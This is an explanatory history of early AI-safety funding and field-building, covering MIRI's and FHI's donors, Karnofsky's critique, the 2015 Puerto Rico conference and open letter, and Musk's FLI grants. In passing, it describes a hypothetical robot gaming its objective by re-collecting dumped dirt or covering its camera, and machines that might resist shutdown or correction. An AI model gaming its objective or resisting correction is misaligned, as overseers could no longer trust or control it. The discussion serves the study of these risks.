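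Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave larger sums. According to Timelines, he led a drive between December 2005 and February 2006 that matched donations up to $100,000, and he joined the institute's board of advisers. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. These three gifts made up most of the institute's public support. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation's lifetime total as $1,627,000.

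Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also helped the institute start its annual Singularity Summit, which first met at Stanford in May 2006. Admission was free for the first two years, and the 2007 Summit cost the institute about $102,000. The institute then began charging for tickets and taking sponsors, and by 2010 the Summit made a profit. The talks covered many future technologies besides AI, so the Summit did more for the institute's publicity than for its research.

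The institute's financial controls were weak. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, about 22 percent of that year's budget. The institute reported the theft, pressed criminal charges and put her in charge of compliance.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was one of Skype's founding engineers and sold his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018) describes how he became interested in the subject. In 2007 he found Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writings, more than a thousand articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading them. Then he emailed him, and around 2009 the two talked for four hours in Millbrae, California. Tallinn gave the institute $5,000.

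By 2018 he had given it more than $600,000 and FHI more than $310,000. He also put almost $200,000 into starting the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. He spread his money over groups with different approaches, hoping that one of them would work.

Tallinn explained his reasons in a phone call and emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published. He said that he knew little about the institute's research output. He valued the institute mostly for having pointed out the problem, and thought it already had enough money for what it was doing. But he put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster in double digits, which gave him reason to donate before the institute had produced much. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where doing nothing is worse than trying a doubtful cure.

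Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted that anyone understood the danger well enough to help. Tallinn had compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off.

### Readers who became donors

Yudkowsky's writing also brought in people with less to give. He founded LessWrong in February 2009, and a year later began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial fan fiction whose hero reasons like a scientist. Surveys later found that at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first encountered the institute through the story. The institute turned readers into donors with matching drives. In one, in the winter of 2010–11, Tallinn and another supporter, Edwin Evans, matched up to $125,000 in donations.

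MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over its whole history, but the large ones mattered most. In *SIAI—An Examination*, a prospective donor admitted having expected mainly small gifts from enthusiasts and being badly wrong.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the later filings:

| Year | Contributions | Programme income, mostly the Summit until 2012 | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
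| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $702,000 |
| 2014 | $1,238,000 | $7,000 | $948,000 |

Contributions over the five years came to about $5 million.

### FHI and the university

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, a British writer on information technology who had endowed a school for research on the century's large problems at Oxford. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, lists its main funding before the large grants of later years:

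| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 |

The list leaves out FHI's first major project, a study of the ethics of human enhancement that the European Union paid for from 2006 to 2008. FHI's researchers produced what the grant required and used the rest of their time for questions they cared about more.

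Apart from the director, FHI had three salaried researchers in its early years. They felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal work, and sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in funding. Outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, so the pressure also affected whom FHI could hire. In a LessWrong comment that Sandberg reprints, a member of the institute blamed its scattered research on a lack of unrestricted money, writing that "we have to chase academic funding pots." The writer worried that private donors would hold the less relevant work against FHI.

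The researchers published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, among other work, but AI was not yet central to their academic research. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical AI safety. The Martin School's money came through the university but was philanthropic, and an ordinary research grant with fixed deliverables might not have allowed this change of plan.

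The Singularity Institute had far more freedom. Its donors mostly let it decide what to do, so Yudkowsky could spend years writing essays about rationality without approval from a journal or grant panel. When GiveWell (2011) interviewed its staff, he was earning about $80,000 a year, and visiting fellows received room and board, with $1,500 a month for some. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, was also interested in organising clever people to solve important problems unrelated to AI. A grant panel would probably have stopped much of this, along with the online writing that attracted Tallinn and many other supporters. But nobody outside the institute was responsible for separating the useful experiments from the distractions.

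### Why public agencies and companies stayed away

Academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious discipline. Sandberg points out that FHI started with none of these, and the Singularity Institute had even fewer academic credentials. Public science agencies usually ask established specialists to judge proposals, and here they were doubtful. The AAAI panel of 2008–09 reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, although its members thought research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable.

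The institute also seems to have made little effort to win such grants. As late as October 2013, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, listed "trying out grant writing to see if that works" among the staff's current experiments (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

Companies had little reason to pay for protection against machines that nobody could yet build, especially when competitors would benefit too. Amlin paid FHI to work on a more immediate problem. Insurers across the industry used the same few models of catastrophe risk, so a shared error could make many of them fail at once. The work produced a scoring system for this danger in 2015, but Sandberg calls the subject "not a natural fit" for FHI. Google supported one project connected with the Singularity Institute, paying for eleven interns to work on OpenCog in the summer of 2008, but OpenCog's aim was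 to build general AI.

### Karnofsky's case against giving

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell wrote the nearest thing to an outside review of the institute. He first argued on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010) that AI posed enormous risks and that people should stop laughing at the subject, but that the institute was not a strong choice for a donor. He gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012.

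Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built a superhuman AI with a goal it believed was friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. The proof could contain a mistake, the definition of safety could be wrong, or the AI could have a faulty picture of the world. He cited a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice. More generally, he argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

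Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute ignored "tool" AI, such as Google Maps. He wrote that a tool and an agent differ in one step of a program. Both calculate which action would score highest, but the tool then explains the result to the user, while the agent takes the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can choose to build the tool. He knew the counterargument that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power quickly. But he argued that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of friendliness, so security that stopped people from launching unsafe agents would be better protection.

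Tallinn had pointed out a weakness in this a year earlier. A tool that can predict the results of any action becomes an agent once somebody connects it to a simple program that repeatedly queries it for an action and carries out the answer. His example was a program that queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, but worried more about a person using it to seize power. Developers now make agents in much the way Tallinn described, by running a language model in a loop and executing its output.

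Third, Karnofsky thought that the institute's scenario depended on too many separate assumptions. Specialised programs might transform the world before general AI arrived, and make any theory written in 2012 useless. Making a program intelligent might also be much the same task as making it do what people want, since developers judged an assistant like Siri by how helpful it was. He thought there was more than a 90 percent chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. Developers of language models now train for ability and helpfulness together, which partly supports his view, but they still have to work separately on stopping models from cheating or deceiving their users.

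He concluded that the institute's theoretical work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would increase the danger.

His criticisms of the organisation did not depend on these arguments. He said the staff claimed unusual insight into rational thinking but had few achievements to support this claim, and that they avoided tests such as developing a product that people would buy. They spent more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. He knew of no public statement by Thiel or Kurzweil endorsing the institute's specific views, and after hearing both men at Summits he suspected that they disagreed with them. The theft and the lack of a satisfactory public explanation also bothered him.

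Supporters of the Singularity Institute often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction justified a donation. He rejected this reasoning, and pointed out that Yudkowsky and Vassar did too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that legally owns the money but lets the donor recommend grants. They could then wait for a better organisation, and the institute would have a reason to improve.

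### The institute's reply

Muehlhauser had read a draft of the critique and agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in print. In July, Muehlhauser (2012) defended the institute's mission in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. He argued that preventing a disaster from synthetic biology, for example, would give humanity a few years or decades before the next dangerous technology, whereas a friendly superintelligence could protect it permanently. He answered the charge that new tools would make the institute's theories obsolete by saying that a specialised team was needed partly to judge which research would still be useful after such changes. Yudkowsky wrote a separate reply about tool AI.

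Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised response, and the institute's three replies totalled 13,940. Some readers were unimpressed, including one who summed up most of the arguments as "yes we are bad but we will improve".

The two sides never agreed on what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser compared it with other charities working on existential risk and thought it did well. Karnofsky compared it with every other use of a donor's money, and held that the broader its mission, the more impressive its staff should be. His standard makes sense for a donor with no fixed cause, but a donor who has already decided that AI risk matters most can learn little from it except to wait.

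The institute did change. In the discussion of the reply, its staff said they were hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit their accounts, but needed donations to pay for this. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an independent accountant's review for every year from 2012 to 2015, and a full audit from 2016. In the second half of 2012 the institute started a monthly newsletter, held its first workshop on logic and probability, and sold the Summit to Singularity University, a company that runs courses on new technology. Its expenses fell by almost half in 2013 as it concentrated on mathematical research.

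Karnofsky deserves only part of the credit for the institute's changes. Muehlhauser had become executive director in November 2011, and in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he described comprehensive changes that were already under way. The institute had announced a separate organisation for its rationality training three days before the critique appeared. Few donors followed Karnofsky's advice to withhold money, since contributions rose by about half in 2012 and by another third in 2013.

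### How Open Philanthropy came to AI

Karnofsky said in 2012 that reducing existential risk was a promising cause even if the institute was a poor charity. He kept looking into it through GiveWell Labs, a branch of GiveWell that could consider any type of giving. GiveWell Labs worked with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records a discussion from that January in which Karnofsky said he was interested in "global catastrophic risks" and saw no sharp line between these and risks of extinction.

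The staff first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had given so little attention to arguments about AI risk. In early 2014 they interviewed three, including Stuart Russell. The staff paused this work when they heard of a conference on the subject planned for January 2015, which they attended. That year the project made AI risk one of its priorities, and it explained why in an overview published in August.

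GiveWell now argued that very capable AI might arrive within decades, that losing control of it could be catastrophic, and that almost nobody with expertise in machine learning was working on the problem. Its overview named one major donor, Elon Musk, who had just given $10 million for research grants. Researchers had submitted more than 300 applications for those grants, requesting nearly $100 million, so they evidently wanted to do the work. GiveWell also recommended studying military and political misuse of AI, which MIRI and FHI had mostly neglected.

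The overview still described Karnofsky's 2012 argument that tools would come before agents as plausible, but the kind of work on offer had changed. Amodei, who had been sceptical in 2011, was now one of the project's two main advisers on AI, with Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. They suggested problems that researchers could study on existing systems, such as making a program recognise when its predictions are unreliable. Such experiments provided the feedback that Karnofsky had found missing from the institute's theory.

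One of the overview's arguments was weak because it treated the signatures on the open letter of January 2015 as a reason for funding, regardless of what the signers believed. Many leading AI researchers had signed the letter, and GiveWell was unsure whether they meant to endorse work on loss of control. It reasoned that if they did, this was evidence that the problem was serious. If they had signed without thinking about it, the experts were neglecting the question, which was also a reason to fund it.

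GiveWell gave more weight to the possibility that early grants would be wasted, because others might do the most important work later, when the danger was closer and easier to understand. It decided to go ahead because building a research community could take many years, and some risks might arrive sooner than expected.

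## How did a conference and an open letter turn the worry into a research programme in 2015?

By the end of 2014, AI safety had a best-selling book and a few committed donors, but very few people who built AI systems worked on it. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers and safety theorists together in Puerto Rico, then published an open letter and a list of research problems that both groups could support. The AI profession had already looked into the subject and at first found little cause for alarm.

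### Earlier attempts from inside the profession

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the AAAI, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. After several months of emails and phone calls they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. (FLI chose the same place for its 2017 conference.)

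*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes the work of three subgroups. The subgroup on long-term concerns doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and suggested telling the public how unlikely this was. Its members did not all agree. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, David McAllester, who chaired the discussion of long-term control, thought that machines would definitely learn to improve themselves eventually. The other two subgroups covered nearer-term problems such as privacy, legal liability, malicious software that learns about its victims, and programs that cannot explain their reasoning.

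The panel was calm partly because AI was advancing slowly. AI researchers in 2009 openly called their progress somewhat disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 met during a moratorium on experiments that had suddenly become possible.

Horvitz thought the questions needed more than one meeting. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year study to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. According to Grosz and Stone's *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, launched in December 2014 and issued its first report in September 2016. A new group of experts reports every five years, and AI100 has announced a report for 2026.

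In *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) proposed 18 topics for the study, including loss of control. He expected delays in adopting useful AI, in hospitals for example, to remain a bigger problem than the dangers some people feared. But he wanted researchers to examine those dangers, either to reduce them or to show that they could not arise. He also worried that public anxiety might slow or stop valuable research.

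### What had changed since 2009

Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference, that the 2009 panel saw no great urgency and found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, by his account, a good fraction of AI researchers thought that progress was accelerating dramatically.

He gave machine perception as the main reason. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that relied on something else to tell them what was in front of them. Selman said that even Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, drove "blind". Once neural networks could recognise objects and speech, researchers could connect that earlier work to the real world. The networks' success surprised the field because their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and many researchers had given up on them. Those ideas had needed several orders of magnitude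 more computing power and data to work.

Selman also explained why AI researchers could not simply copy the biologists. Recombinant DNA experiments posed immediate risks, which laboratories could reduce with physical containment and a ban on certain experiments. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but they could hardly ban the face recognition and self-driving technology that such drones would use. He thought building safeguards into AI systems was more promising, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program that monitors a system as it runs.

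### The conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk provided the money and organisational help. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee of eleven, including DeepMind's three founders, the pair who wrote the standard AI textbook and both chairs of the AAAI panel. Only two members, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the physicist Max Tegmark, came from outside AI. AI professors probably found it easier to attend because the invitation came from respected colleagues.

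The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat another person's remarks without permission. The programme covered AI's effect on the economy, when human-level AI might arrive, whether an intelligence explosion was possible, and the law. It left more than two hours each afternoon for free time and small discussions on the beach. Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on its panel.

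About 80 people appear in the group photograph, including Bill Hibbard, who had quarrelled with Yudkowsky over smiley faces, and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who would co-found OpenAI at the end of the year. Some of the AI researchers were worried too. In a talk quoted on Slate Star Codex, Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, saw a significant chance of human-level AI within his listeners' lifetimes and expected that such machines "will not be under our control".

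Open Philanthropy, which sent staff to the conference, judged that it had attracted prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety and led many of them to take the subject more seriously. Open Philanthropy was sympathetic to FLI, since it published this assessment when giving FLI $100,000. But the letter shows that at least some prominent researchers were willing to support safety research publicly.

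### The letter

FLI published the letter within a week of the conference. On 11 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories, and within days there were more than 1,000. *AI Magazine*, the AAAI's journal, reported nearly 7,000 when it printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue. The number had passed 8,000 by the time Russell and colleagues released the 2016 version of their research priorities paper, and FLI's counter now shows 11,251.

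The letter's only recommendation was to expand research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and an attached document gave examples of that research. The letter did not call for any law, pause or limit on AI research, and it did not mention superintelligence or extinction. It mentioned "pitfalls" and the possibility of ending disease and poverty.

The letter's mild wording helped it attract a wide range of signatories. The three best-known researchers in neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all signed, as did Stephen Hawking, Musk, the head of the chip company Nvidia and most of the safety theorists. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI and a critic of Bostrom's book, also signed. Tegmark had circulated the letter partly to find common ground between people like Bostrom and people like Etzioni, who felt that one-sided press coverage was giving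 AI a bad name.

A signature is therefore weak evidence of what the signer feared. Hinton has since put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, according to Fortune (2026). LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" in a 2023 interview quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

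### Four ways for a system to go wrong

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Tegmark wrote the attached document with help from people at the conference. They divided the technical work into four problems:

- **Verification:** how to prove that a system has the properties its designers specified. "Did I build the system right?"
- **Validity:** how to make sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted. "Did I build the right system?"
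- **Security:** how to stop outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** how people can keep meaningful control once the system is running. "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Computer scientists could already verify some ordinary software, and had proved that the whole core of one operating system, seL4, matched a formal description of what it should do. Russell and colleagues hoped to build AI on verified software like this, and to prove properties of its separate parts that would together guarantee how the whole system behaved. But a robot is harder to verify than an operating system, which runs on a known machine, because the robot's designers only partly know the surroundings it will act in.

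Learning makes verification harder still. Theorists can prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases. Suppose a program chooses among |H| possible rules and finds one that fits all its training examples. A standard result guarantees this level of accuracy if the number of examples, n, satisfies

n ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A small neural network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings. Under the theorem, it would need about 2.2 billion training examples to guarantee, with 99 percent confidence, an error rate of at most 1 percent. Real networks usually work with far fewer examples, but then the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also assumes that the cases a system encounters in use resemble its training examples, which may not be true for a self-driving car in an unfamiliar city.

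### What a proof leaves out

Russell and colleagues gave the general form of a verification theorem as: if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ. Here φ stands for the designers' assumptions about the world, and ψ for what they require of the system. Even a system with a perfect proof of this kind can fail people in two ways.

One is that the assumption φ is false. Suppose engineers prove that a car will always stop before hitting an obstacle if the road is dry. On ice the theorem is still true, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop.

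The other is that ψ is not what people wanted. The document borrows an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its container. If there are 10 grams of dirt on the floor, a robot working as intended collects 10 grams and stops. A robot that collects the dirt, then dumps it and collects it again nine times, scores 100 grams and can continue forever. This second robot satisfies ψ better. The designers should have specified a clean floor instead of a large amount of collected dirt.

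The two failures can overlap, because a bad requirement may do no harm as long as the assumptions hold. If dirt could never get back out of the container, the requirement "collect as much as possible" would produce a clean floor, and the designers might never notice their mistake.

A corrected ψ can still be wrong. A robot that judges the floor's cleanliness through a camera could satisfy it by covering the lens. No theorem can show that the new requirement is right, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to check it against. Programmers outside AI have the same problem, and often find a correct specification harder to write than correct code.

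### Jobs, lawsuits and very capable machines

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" opens with economics rather than computer science. It asks which jobs machines will take over and when, whether automation will increase inequality, and whether a basic income would help. It also points out that unemployment is not the same as leisure. Some groups, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar, have lived well without needing to work, and the paper asks what made the difference.

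The legal part deals with privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, car makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits." They could lose in court even though their cars had made roads safer, because the families of those who died would know whom to sue and the people saved would not know they had been saved.

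The last part, on long-term research, returns to the same four problems for machines that can do most intellectual work better than people:

| Problem | Near-term research | Long-term research |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a vehicle's software meets its specification | Prove that a system stays safe after rewriting itself |
| Validity | Write requirements that match what users want | Build systems that learn people's values |
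| Security | Keep attackers out | Contain an AI that might itself act as an attacker |
| Control | Hand control from computer to driver safely | Build systems that don't resist correction or shutdown |

The logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This complicates verification when an AI has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. If both use the same logic, the AI cannot simply prove that logic sound. It could approve a successor with weaker logic, but repeating this would make each generation worse at reasoning than the last.

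On validity, Russell and colleagues found it impractical to write human values down. Nobody can turn even a whole body of law into a formula, and a literal version would work badly because legislators expect people to apply the law with judgement. The document instead suggests inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what somebody wants by watching what they do. The system needs an assumption about how rational the person is, or it might take a mistake for a preference.

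"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is most cautious about the intelligence explosion. It quotes the AAAI panel, including the panel's scepticism and its call for more research, and then the questions about loss of control from Stanford's study. The bibliography also lists several technical reports that MIRI published itself, so readers of the AAAI's magazine saw that work cited alongside mainstream computer science.

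Treating near and distant problems together made good technical sense. The vacuum cleaner and a superintelligence with a badly worded goal fail in the same way, and a researcher can study the failure in the vacuum cleaner. Combining them also made diplomatic sense, because researchers could join the programme whatever they thought about superintelligence. The disadvantage was that they could support the whole programme while working only on its more conventional half.

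Bloomberg Businessweek's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (2023) pointed out that neither the letter nor its attachment mentioned the danger of self-interested companies dominating the field. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, recalled that giant companies were not yet competing with one another. This only partly excuses the omission, since Google had bought DeepMind a year before the conference and researchers from both attended.

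### Was it too early?

Some critics called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues strongly rejected. The text supports them, since it contains no call to stop building anything, and self-driving cars that people can trust would help the industry. The charge better fits the press coverage. In January 2015, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* attacked journalists who did hardly any reporting beyond reading the letter and again quoted Musk and Hawking on doomsday.

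The more serious objection was that the long-term research was premature. At a symposium during the main machine-learning conference in December 2015, Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about travel to the star system Alpha Centauri. Conn (2015) reports in *The AI Wars*, an account written for FLI, that LeCun also considered human-level AI too distant to spend time on, and that both men thought progress might stall for years or decades. LeCun added that he saw no reason to build a survival instinct into a machine. This did not answer Omohundro's argument that a machine may protect itself without such an instinct, because it cannot finish its task once it is switched off.

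Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Etzioni's objection that the popular picture of dangerous AI confuses intelligence with autonomy. The two do differ, but a developer can easily add autonomy to an intelligent system, as Tallinn had told Karnofsky.

The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Ng said he was glad that other people were studying AI ethics, though he didn't want to do it himself. Shane Legg of DeepMind replied to the sceptics that it was better to prepare early than to start when answers were already needed. Tom Dietterich, the AAAI's president, and Horvitz took a middle position in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). They wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control even if the danger seemed tiny and remote, a point that Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here’s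 what researchers are doing* highlighted.

In the priorities document, Russell and colleagues answered the sceptics by comparing research spending to home insurance. A homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire, because a non-negligible chance of one justifies a modest payment. They argued that a non-negligible chance of human-level AI likewise justifies modest spending on research. They added that few people could be very confident that the chance was negligible, since experts have wrongly dismissed technologies before. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

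Rutherford's mistake shows that a great expert can be wrong about what is impossible. But it is a hand-picked case, and many past forecasts about AI expected too much progress.

The insurance analogy leaves out two steps. Homeowners insure against the fire itself, but the document's probability is the chance that AI research succeeds, which is not yet a disaster. And an insurer has to pay after a fire, whereas safety research may achieve nothing. The full calculation is:

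value of research = P(AI succeeds) × P(disaster if it does) × loss × share of the risk that research removes

If, to use invented numbers, each probability is 10 percent and the loss is $10 trillion, research that removes a thousandth of the risk is worth $100 million, ten times the grant Musk gave FLI that month. If it removes only one part in 100,000, it is worth $1 million and the grant was not worth its cost. Ng's comparison is about the share of the risk that research can remove. People who worry about Alpha Centauri today can do almost nothing useful about it, however bad the journey might be.

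The document's near-term half is therefore its best defence against Ng. Work on verification and security would make cars and software safer even if human-level AI never came, so insurance against such AI did not have to be its only justification. Research on self-modifying machines had no such second use, so the sceptics had a stronger case against it.

The sceptics have done badly on timing. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, one of the conference's organisers, said in May 2026 that artificial general intelligence could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). If he is right, the researchers who started in 2015 will have had about fifteen years to prepare.

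## How was Musk's $10 million given out, and what did it achieve?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the first open competition for AI safety grants, mostly with Elon Musk's money. It chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications. The competition brought some leading academic AI researchers into safety research and led to dozens of papers. But many grants were too small to pay for one doctoral student, and hardly any of the money went to deep learning, the kind of AI that soon dominated the field.

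### Warnings and a pledge

In August 2014, Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October, an audience member asked him about AI when he spoke at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat". People remembered his comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", which Kedmey (2014) used in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Silicon Republic reported that he was also increasingly inclined to want some regulatory oversight.

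On 15 January 2015, FLI announced that Musk would give $10 million for a worldwide research programme. He had spoken at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico at the start of the month, and the open letter had come out days before the announcement. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) included his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money.

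The letter had a practical result within a week, when Musk offered to fund the additional research that every signatory had endorsed.

### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a public request for research proposals on 22 January. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes a first wave of about $6 million. FLI planned to keep the other $4 million for the areas that turned out best.

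Applicants could ask for a project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 to support a small team for up to three years, or a centre grant of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million to set up a new research centre on AI policy and forecasting. The topics came from the research priorities document that accompanied the open letter. Work that only made AI more capable was not eligible. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time, but a project on existing systems could qualify as a first step.

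FLI also told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a bad candidate for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science, or for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This makes sense for a small funder, because funding work that an agency would have funded anyway changes very little. But the rule is hard to apply, because the people best able to write a rigorous computer science proposal were often those who already held agency grants for similar work.

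Universities normally keep part of a research grant as overhead, to cover buildings and administration. FLI capped this at 15 percent. If overhead is charged as a percentage of research costs, a $250,000 grant leaves about $217,000 for research at 15 percent, compared with about $167,000 at 50 percent. The cap therefore left more of Musk's money for research, but a professor whose university charged more had to negotiate an exception or find another organisation to administer the grant.

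FLI expected to spend very roughly 50 percent on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent on education, but the final shares would depend on the applications it received.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation held Musk's money in a donor-advised fund. FLI collected the applications, organised the reviews and advised the foundation, which then paid each researcher's institution. Afterwards FLI followed the research through progress reports, while the foundation dealt with the universities' grants offices.

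### Two rounds of review

For the first round of grants, applicants had until 1 March to submit a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a centre), a short draft budget and a CV. FLI's reviewers then invited the stronger applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence, and a panel met in late June to rank them. FLI announced the winners on 1 July, less than six months after the pledge.

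The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* reports 16 reviewers and $105 million in requests, or about $350,000 per applicant. About one applicant in eight won a grant, but the grants totaled only about 6% of the money requested by all applicants.

Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely because it was considering adding money. Howie Lempel, who led its work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers. Amodei, who would co-found the AI company Anthropic in 2021, also joined the review panel.

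Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that Amodei argued for moving 11 proposals to the second round and that ten of them advanced. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn. Open Philanthropy's impression was that none of the ten would have passed the first round without him, and it took the four grants as a sign that his presence had helped. The grants show that other reviewers came to agree with him after reading the full proposals, but not that the research was good.

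The partnership was awkward at times. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that FLI was both a colleague, with a reason to point out weak proposals, and a fundraiser, with a reason to make the whole batch look strong. Before the second round, FLI asked how much Open Philanthropy might contribute and passed on an estimate, based on a poll of the reviewers, of how many first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than estimated.

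A bigger problem was the pressure on budgets. After the first round, FLI emailed the finalists that it expected a $250,000 project to have a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project to have a better chance still. It urged them to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". In its original call, FLI had set the minimum for a project at about $100,000. A professor at a leading university now had to write 15 pages with a fairly small chance of success, and the grant itself would be fairly small.

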